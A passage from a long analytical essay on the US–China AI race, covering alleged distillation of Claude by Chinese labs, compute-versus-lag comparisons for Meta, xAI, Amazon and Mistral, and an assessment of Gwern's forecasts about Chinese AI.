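Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using tools. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of taking 28 million more, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Its September report covered seven Chinese labs and gave numbers for five of them. Those for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were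 far higher than before:

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Average per day in the September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
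| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 130 billion tokens, over 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained only 1.5 billion, so the February accusation against DeepSeek was fairly minor, unlike the July one.

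Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, rather than as training data. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. If so, anyone who tested those models through the companies' own services may have been partly testing Claude. CAISI avoided that problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the model itself.

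Anthropic says it is highly confident about which lab was behind each campaign, partly because technical records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

### Washington's response

On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill on distillation that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, issued a memo on distillation that named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The State Department then sent diplomats a cable instructing them to raise the issue abroad, which mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

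The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Claude Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wouldn't confirm that K3 was distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. But by the end of September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

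According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said on 8 September that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies also said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5.

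Anthropic's September report only partly supports the charge about Fable. It says the campaigns targeted the company's Opus models, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, which Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have had other evidence.

"The core" also seems too strong. Zhipu and MiniMax used 77–88% of their research compute for things other than final training runs, according to Denain and Wu. Some of that may have been used to process copied data, but labs that mainly copied would have little reason to devote so much compute to experiments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

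### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. The second point is easier to defend, since American labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects specifically to copying a competitor's model in secret and against its terms of service.

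The companies have said less. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba didn't respond to the state-run Global Times about Anthropic's June accusation. The Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean at a research institute run by SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused in its September report.

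CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies, saying the companies trained on their work without permission. The lawsuits make the companies' complaint look hypocritical, but they have no bearing on how much Chinese models have gained from Claude.

### How much copying is worth

Epoch AI asks whether copying helps labs with little compute more than it helps the leaders. If both gain equally from a new idea, the idea does not reduce the advantage of having ten times as much compute.

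Papers and job changes probably don't favour the followers much, because the leaders read the same papers and can pay more for the same people. One economic study found that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2–3%. The benefit is real but small next to a tenfold difference in compute. Followers also have to run experiments to find out which ideas work.

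Distillation mainly helps labs behind the frontier, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch gives two rough indications of how much it helps. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

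If the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lab with a tenth as much is about 11 months behind. If distillation makes that lab's compute three times as effective, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, or about six months. The factor of three is only an example of "several", but the six-month result is close to most estimates of the Chinese lag.

The gain from distillation may be smaller than it appears. Epoch warns that distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general. Open models, most of them Chinese, trail further on private tests than on public ones, as one would expect if Epoch is right.

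Anthropic concludes that distillation makes export controls more important, because copying on a large scale takes advanced chips. That is only half right. Training a model the size of V3 on 100 billion copied tokens takes

6 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

or less than 1% of V3's pre-training, and the teacher's chips do the work of writing the answers. A lab needs far more chips to build a good base model first. The Information reports that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, and would need more of them for the larger K4. Distillation therefore doesn't free Chinese labs from the controls, but chip controls aren't a good way to stop distillation either.

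### Chinese models in Western products

American companies borrow from Chinese labs too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune (2026). Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. This is the same kind of borrowing that Anthropic complains about, except that Moonshot had published the model's weights.

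The leading labs can also use what Chinese labs publish, such as DeepSeek's memory compression and reinforcement learning methods. Outsiders can't tell how much of it they use, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they build their models. Epoch has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data, but offers no evidence for them.

Chinese labs give away their trained models and many of their methods, while the leading American labs sell access to their models' answers and keep their methods secret.

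### Whether a copier can take the lead

A lab can't learn from a model until it can use it. If the leader keeps a new model private for two months, and the follower then takes three months to collect answers and train on them, the follower is five months behind. Working faster shortens only the three months of collection and training. MiniMax worked quickly, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The leader can also keep its best model private for longer or hide the model's reasoning. Even Kratsios's memo accepted that copied models don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

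But a student can outdo its teacher in some ways. If the teacher solves a problem 40% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.6^8, or about 98%. If the student's developers can check the answers and train it only on the correct ones, it may become more reliable than the teacher. It can also combine the strengths of several teachers, then improve through its own reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that a lab needs reinforcement learning anyway, because imitation alone rarely produces broad reasoning ability.

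Kimi K3 is some evidence that a model can surpass the models it learns from. It topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that compares AI models, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But K3 did much worse than the best American models on the official hacking tests, so it had surpassed the models it supposedly learned from only in some areas.

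Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a more puzzling case. Anthropic warned that the model's hacking ability rivalled that of Claude Mythos, but Mythos isn't open to the public and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it. Zhipu must have got that ability elsewhere. Anthropic says Zhipu copied from another American lab's top model, but Zhipu's researchers also built their own hacking exercises, so some of the skill may be their own work.

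ByteDance is a useful but imperfect comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance isn't among the seven labs Anthropic accused. If its models kept pace with Moonshot's, copying would look less important. But ByteDance is also much richer than Moonshot, and its money and chips could make up for what it lost by not copying.

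Distillation probably keeps Chinese labs several months closer to the frontier than they would otherwise be, but it offers no obvious way to overtake the leading labs. To lead in every area, a lab would need new methods and enough compute to test them.

Anthropic's countermeasures should provide a better test. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had, in early results, cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month, probably too soon to be affected. If Chinese labs depend on Claude as much as the accusations imply, and can't get enough from other American models, their lag should grow in 2027.

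## Well-supplied Western labs that also trail

Meta, xAI and Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells and have bought enormous numbers, yet in autumn 2026 all three trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Moonshot was ahead of them on the Artificial Analysis index. If Chinese labs trailed only because they lacked chips, these three companies should have been level with the leading labs.

### Meta

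Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, more than Alibaba planned to spend on AI in three years. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab had the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, not far below Anthropic's 1.2 million.

For a while, computing power was nearly enough to keep a lab at the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had a simple design that used computing power inefficiently, but Meta had enough to train it anyway, and the model came out only 71 days behind the frontier.

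The next generation went badly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that Llama 4 was training on more than 100,000 H100s. But Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two models Meta released in April 2025, had just 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens:

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third less than DeepSeek had used for V3, on 2,048 weaker chips. Meta was also training Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that served as a teacher for the smaller models. Behemoth would have needed about 16 times as much computation as V3 to train on 30 trillion tokens, but Meta never released it. So Meta had the chips, but its released models did not reflect most of what those chips could do.

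Maverick also couldn't reason at length, although OpenAI had shown o1 seven months earlier and DeepSeek had published a working method in January. Meta advertised second place on Arena's leaderboard, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. According to Fortune (2026), critics also accused Meta of training on test questions, and an executive who has since left denied it.

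Zuckerberg responded by recruiting experienced people from outside Meta. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. The recruits included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, and Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT.

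The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth, behind one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Life After Llama* points out that it was weak at programming and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools). By September Meta seemed to have nearly caught up. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that only two Claude models were ahead of Meta's latest, though only Meta's partners could use the version with that score.

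Artificial Analysis then changed its tests. In November 2026, Meta's newer and larger Muse Wonder scored 44 on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, also scores 44, according to Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026). Muse Wonder therefore only tied with K3, which had scored 57 on the old index, five points below Meta's previous model, Muse Spark 1.3.

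The new tests may happen to cover skills that Meta neglected. Or Muse Spark may have been somewhat overfitted to the kind of task in the old tests, which is the usual complaint about Chinese models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version of the new model, does better on tasks Meta hadn't trained for than Muse Spark's results would predict. Meta attributes this to a larger base model.

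Comparing 44 with 65 is a little unfair to Meta, because Fable 5.2 came out later than Muse Wonder and Artificial Analysis tested the standard version of Muse Wonder. Meta offers the other version, Muse Wonder Full, only to subscribers of its programming tool. Still, Full would have to score 21 points higher than the standard version to match Fable 5.2, while Moonshot gained 11 points by upgrading from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

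K3 also allows a rough estimate of Meta's lag. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot had promised to do that by 27 July, so a closed model must have reached K3's level around late April. Meta's Muse Wonder reached it on 12 October, between five and six months later. This estimate mixes two indices, so it could easily be off by a month or two.

### xAI

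xAI's early record is the best evidence that chips can take a new lab to the front. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. In 2024 it installed 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months, then doubled the number. In July 2025 its Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, when the company was little more than two years old.

It didn't stay there, even though Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 0.6 million H100s by the end of that year. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) scored Grok 4.5 at 54 in July 2026, against 57 for Kimi K3 and 59 for OpenAI's best model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) treats Grok 4.5 as effectively tied with GPT-5.5, which dates from late April. That would put Grok 4.5 two to three months behind.

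xAI's position depends on the month and the task. In August Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of agentic work, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported. In September Musk judged Grok 4.7 to be about as good as Opus 5.0 but not 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). And on 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI hadn't yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) adds that he expected Grok 5 could overtake it within months. Musk has every reason to promote Grok, so his admission deserves more weight than his forecast.

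EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk attributed the model's delay partly to a rewrite, in C and C++, of xAI's software for reinforcement learning and for running models. He didn't blame a shortage of chips. The team had also reworked many of its training examples. In mid-September Musk had expected the model to finish training within the week, though he may have meant only pre-training. Eight weeks later it was in reinforcement learning.

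Meituan had to rewrite much of its software because its chips were unreliable, but xAI chose to rewrite its own while using some of the best chips in the world. Such rewrites take engineers' time, and a bigger cluster doesn't shorten the work much.

### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It was just under six months behind the frontier that day by Raschka's measure, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and activates 55 billion of them on each token, about half as many as Kimi K3.

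Amazon is a weak test of whether chips are enough to reach the frontier. It spent about $130 billion on capital goods in 2025, but most of its AI chips serve cloud customers, and outsiders don't know how many its own researchers can use. Amazon has also invested billions in Anthropic, one of its biggest cloud customers, and can sell Claude to anyone who wants the best model. It therefore had good reason to build a cheap model of its own rather than try to match Claude.

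Mistral, the French lab, can legally buy unlimited chips but can't afford very many. It trained Large 3, its flagship of December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, a cluster not much bigger than the one DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier. By Mistral's own account, the model entered Arena's leaderboard in sixth place among open-weight models. Mistral had raised €1.7 billion three months before the release, in a round led by ASML. Its record fits the money explanation better than the hardware one. China's poorer start-ups would be in much the same position if Washington lifted the export controls.

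### Compute and lag side by side

| Lab | Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | Model | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (estimate, end of 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 | none |
| Meta | 1 million (estimate, end of 2025) | Muse Wonder | 5–6 months (rough estimate) |
| xAI | 0.6 million (estimate, end of 2025) | Grok 4.5 | 2–3 months (rough estimate) |
| Amazon | unknown for its own models | Ergo | just under 6 months |
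| Mistral | unknown; used 3,000 H200s for this model | Large 3 | no comparable figure |
| Moonshot | unknown | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| DeepSeek | 20,000 (founder's reported figure, May 2026) | V4 Pro | 2–8 months, depending on the tests |

Among labs that trail the frontier, lag has little to do with compute. In Tadepalli's formula, research speed rises with experiment compute to the power 0.45. If the labs differed only in chips, Meta would therefore do research 92% as fast as Anthropic, xAI 73% as fast and DeepSeek 16% as fast. Meta should then be almost level with Anthropic and DeepSeek far behind, but Meta's and DeepSeek's actual lags overlap.

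Moonshot doesn't publish its computing capacity, but it is almost certainly a small fraction of Meta's. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it couldn't serve them.

The table mostly lists labs that trail, though, so it is easy to read too much into it. Epoch AI's estimates cover five American labs with at least 0.6 million H100 equivalents. Three of them lead the field and a fourth led it briefly, while none of China's dozens of developers ever has. Labs with large stocks of chips clearly tend to be more successful, even if success is partly why they have the chips.

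### Why a rich lab might trail

A late start explains some of Meta's trouble, since Muse Wonder came out 14 months after Meta began rebuilding its AI work from scratch. But Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013, while Moonshot only started in 2023. The late start excuses Meta only if the new team gained very little from those ten years of experience, which would suggest that something was wrong with the old team.

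The labs also have different goals. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta was focusing on strong models "at very low cost", and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says Muse Ember offers more intelligence per dollar than its rivals. A focus on low cost is a fair defence of Ember, which costs 14 cents per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and of Amazon's Ergo. It doesn't excuse Muse Wonder, which costs $6.95 per task and which Meta calls a frontier model.

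Meta and xAI use some of their chips to generate images and video and to run their models for the users of large social networks. Epoch's estimate covers Meta's AI lab, so it should already exclude most of the chips that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Even if Meta used 90% of the chips in that estimate to serve users, it would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s left for research, five times DeepSeek's reported total.

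Bad management is harder to measure, but there are signs of it at both companies. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different versions of the model used for different tests. He said Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had fallen out with the new leadership, so he isn't a neutral witness. At xAI, half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026. A company that loses or replaces senior researchers also loses their experience, so outsiders can't easily separate poor management from a shortage of talent.

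Secrecy about training methods is a poor explanation for why Meta trailed in 2025. Once DeepSeek had published R1's training method, any lab with enough chips could try it, and Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek. Yet Meta's next major model after Llama 4 didn't appear until April 2026, almost 15 months after R1. In 2025 Meta probably lacked people who could make a known method work at scale, or an organisation that let them.

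The hiring spree tested that idea, with mixed results. Meta reached fourth place nine months after setting up the new group, about what one would expect if experience had been the obstacle. But the recruits surely also brought some undisclosed methods. More than a year after they arrived, Muse Wonder was still well behind the models their former employers were selling. Either the methods had moved on since the recruits left, or a few dozen highly paid recruits can't replace an organisation that has built one frontier model after another.

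### What Meta's failure says about Moonshot

Meta's case shows that having plenty of chips isn't enough to produce a leading model. It doesn't prove that Chinese labs would still trail if they had plenty, or that export controls don't matter. A lab needs chips, but it also needs the people, methods and organisation to use them. Meta may be short of these other things, while Moonshot is short of chips.

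The comparison may even strengthen the hardware explanation for why the best Chinese labs trail. Suppose Moonshot has a twentieth of Meta's compute and progresses just as fast. By Tadepalli's formula, it would do research about four times as fast as it does now if it had as many chips as Meta.

That figure is probably too high. Some of Moonshot's apparent skill may come from distilling Claude, which helps less as a lab gets closer to the frontier. Moonshot's engineers would also have to learn to run a cluster 20 times larger, and Meta's experience with Behemoth suggests this can go wrong even for a company with good engineers and no supply problems.

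A lab evidently doesn't need Meta's resources to follow the frontier closely, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about two months of it. But taking the lead may require a large stock of chips. When xAI took the lead in July 2025, it had at least 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips in Memphis, ten times the number DeepSeek's founder reportedly claimed almost a year later.

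## Forecasts of Chinese failure and the claim of an AI race

Meta's troubles fit an older argument that Chinese labs would trail even if they could buy all the chips they wanted. The argument was made in November 2024 by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who believed early on that larger models would keep getting better. Gwern's *The State of Chinese AI* presents "an extreme bear case" in which Chinese labs always stay about six months behind and lifting sanctions changes little.

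### Gwern's bear case

Gwern guessed that mainland China already had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H100s, but in small lots, "a dozen here, a thousand there". A frontier training run needs a huge cluster with one owner, in one place, that runs without faults for three months or more. Nobody can assemble such a cluster from chips smuggled in luggage. Elon Musk, by contrast, could build a data centre with over 100,000 chips in about a year, because Nvidia was happy to sell them to him.

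Small lots of chips are enough to train small models and run existing ones. Gwern argued that Chinese companies were therefore all selling much the same thing for almost no profit. Their researchers mostly tried to match what Western labs had already shown to be possible, such as GPT-4's programming skill or OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

Gwern also questioned whether anyone in China would want to take bigger risks. He argued that few people wanted to pay for AI subscriptions in a gloomy economy, and that the founder of a failed start-up might have to repay investors out of his own savings. A successful founder could end up like Alibaba's Jack Ma, who largely disappeared from public view after criticising regulators in 2020. Gwern saw no sign that Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent were willing to train a model on a million chips.

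He was not very confident in these claims and admitted that he knew no Mandarin. He concluded only that it was "far from obvious" that a real AI arms race with China existed.

### Fast followers

The same month, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found none.

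Gwern responded in a comment, which Larks (2024) reposted as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. He drew on a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just visited Beijing and Shanghai. In Gwern's summary, the Chinese felt a "quiet confidence" that they could catch up within a few years of any important breakthrough. They would let the Americans pay for exploration and then undercut them, as the Chinese carmaker BYD has done to Tesla.

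If so, an American sprint to AGI could create the rival it was meant to beat. Success would show that AGI was possible and frighten Beijing into a crash programme, and the United States would have a year or two before China caught up. Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* considers what the United States could do in that time: sabotage Chinese labs, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing, or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and the mild ones don't preserve the lead.

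Gwern compares this to the original Manhattan Project, which continued after its leaders knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme, and which made the Soviet Union want a bomb too. The Soviet Union had already begun its own project during the war with help from spies, but it made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, which is close to what he fears.

Gwern's summary of Hsu was less reliable. In a comment under Larks's post, 1a3orn quoted the podcast, in which Hsu described national plans to build data centres, make chips and avoid falling far behind in the race for AGI. Hsu later confirmed that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, though he thought Chinese officials were less easily impressed by visionaries. His account supports the idea that China was following calmly, but not Gwern's claim that it had no interest in competing.

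### Gwern's three tests

Gwern told readers to check his story against events after six, 12 and 18 months.

| Date | Question | What had happened | Was Gwern right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Are the papers you read in Mandarin or English, and where did the result everyone is copying come from? | Researchers around the world were copying DeepSeek's R1, which DeepSeek had described in English | mostly not |
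| November 2025 | Is the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | No, the largest were in the United States | yes |
| May 2026 | Do you use a Chinese model for the hardest tasks because it is undeniably better? | No, CAISI had just put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind | yes |

R1 came out only two months after Gwern wrote. Gwern's reading list, *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, includes TinyZero, a small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and papers from spring 2025 on teaching small models to reason. In November 2025 Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that "a growing share of cutting edge mindshare" was moving to China. In Gwern's defence, R1 was a response to OpenAI's o1, so people who copied R1 were partly copying o1.

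He was clearly right about data centres. In late 2025 Astral Codex Ten found no Chinese equivalent of the American building boom and cited a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, or 10 times as much if chip smuggling continued at its usual rate.

He was right about the hardest tasks too. In July 2026, the State of AI Report noted that no Chinese model had yet taken and held first place on Arena's overall leaderboard. Kimi K3, released that month, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to scaling01, but it didn't beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on most of them.

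But someone who blamed the lag entirely on export controls would also have passed these two tests. The results count against people who expected China to leap ahead, but they don't show why it didn't. Gwern's boldest claim, that removing the sanctions would change little, is still untested because Beijing restricted purchases of the H200 when Washington allowed them.

### What DeepSeek got past him

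Gwern had described DeepSeek as a maker of cheap models that were good for some things but couldn't "stir the animal spirits". Two months later its app was the most downloaded in America. He had also described Chinese research as polishing and borrowing, but DeepSeek did more than borrow when it worked out how to train a reasoning model, because OpenAI had kept its own method secret.

V3 also weakens the argument about scattered chips. It was trained on 2,048 H800s, about two of Gwern's thousand-chip lots, and came within several months of the frontier. Meituan, which isn't one of the giants whose will Gwern doubted, later assembled 50,000 Chinese chips for one model.

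CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total chip supply matters less than whether it can gather enough chips for one leading lab. It judges that China had enough to match a training run on about 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's first Memphis cluster, but expects a single frontier run to need millions by 2030, which would bring back Gwern's problem on a larger scale.

China's AI chips are scattered across many small data centres. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short pieces by specialists, Kendra Schaefer describes local governments that built data centres to meet targets, often with little regard for demand. She adds that Chinese organisations use cloud services at a rate of 28%, compared with 60% in America, which leaves many small sites competing for the same chips. Beijing plans a national network that would send work to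 idle data centres. This should help with serving users but do little for large training runs.

Gwern's figure of six months has held up best, as Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs trail by an average of seven months. He also thought that each increase in scale might make catching up harder, but so far the lag hasn't grown.

### Money, demand and political risk

Chinese companies seem to want many more chips than they can buy, which suggests that weak demand isn't the main obstacle. They have stockpiled Nvidia chips, rented more abroad and paid extra for smuggled ones. Moonshot had more customers than it could serve by the time it launched Kimi K3.

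Lack of money better explains why the start-ups trail. Anthropic says Chinese labs have neither enough domestic compute nor the revenue and capital to pay for it. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told his investors much the same. But revenue depends partly on chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that a country short of compute can't deploy AI as widely or sell as much of it abroad, so it has less to reinvest.

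Capital has also become easier to raise since Gwern wrote. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and Paul Triolo reports in DigiChina that some large Chinese banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by about 30%. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes a venture fund of 1 trillion yuan, nearly $150 billion, for AI, robotics and other new technologies. Only some of this money will reach AI labs, and they can't use it to buy chips whose sale to them is prohibited.

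Moonshot, a start-up, has the best open-weight model even though Alibaba has much more money, which suggests that money isn't the most important factor. But the comparison leaves out Alibaba's newest model, which is closed.

The evidence on political risk is mixed. Angela Zhang, a law professor, writes in DigiChina that Chinese regulators have been permissive towards generative AI and usually step in only once a problem is obvious. She also warns that sudden policy changes can scare investors, as the earlier crackdown on technology companies did.

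Gwern left one more argument as a question, asking where the European, Japanese and South Korean labs are. Those countries can buy any chip, yet none has a lab level with the American leaders. Mistral comes closest, but it can't afford many chips. Most rich places fail to produce a frontier lab, so China might well have failed even without sanctions. That makes DeepSeek's and Moonshot's performance more impressive, and harder for Gwern to explain.

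### The critics

Gwern was arguing against people like Andrew Burns, who wrote on the forum LessWrong in mid-2024 that American labs no longer had any secrets worth protecting. Chinese companies had produced a convincing video generator and strong language models so quickly that Burns suspected large leaks. He thought it was a mistake to plan AI policy as if China would always be a few steps behind.

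Burns was right that copying would be fast, as R1 soon showed. But DeepSeek probably didn't need a leak to make R1. If every secret had leaked, a lab with enough chips should trail by only the roughly three months it takes to train a copy. The usual lag is longer, so either some secrets haven't leaked or the labs have too few chips.

His specific forecasts did worse than Gwern's. He gave a 60% chance that a Chinese model would top the Arena leaderboard by the end of 2024, a 60% chance that Nvidia would suddenly collapse, and even odds that a Chinese firm would match TSMC's or Samsung's chips within two years, but none of these happened.

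*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, accused the forum's users of underestimating China and refusing to admit it. Its main example was AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy's earlier statement that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that this had been true two years earlier, when only American companies were fueling a race, and that others had since joined. He compared the criticism to blaming someone in 2008 for having said in 2006 that there was no recession.

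That is a fair defence of the description but not of the forecast. People who relied on China staying far behind did need to change their minds, but the post went too far by claiming that China had caught up. Lovely replied that V3 and R1 hadn't moved the frontier, though he thought they had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. He wouldn't call it a race unless a government did something dramatic, such as moving much of its country's compute into a national project. The post's author answered that this was semantics, and that a race was on regardless of Beijing's strategy.

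People in this debate used the word "race" in different ways. It can mean that both countries are trying to reach the same goal, that China could overtake the United States, or that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. A person can believe any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Whether both countries have the same goal

China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of world-leading AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely considers that figure an ordinary industrial target, far too small for a technology expected to transform the whole economy. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide dates the first sign of top-level interest in general AI to a meeting of senior leaders in April 2023.

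The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina. But it mentions AGI only once, in a call to explore paths towards it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) adds that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, without implying a machine that equals or surpasses people, as the American term does. The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI.

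Most of the plan's AI policy is about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone surprisingly subdued for a country with seven of the 28 best models. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials who want AI throughout the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close.

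Some analysts disagree. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies pursue breakthroughs. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also says AGI is one of the national government's aims.

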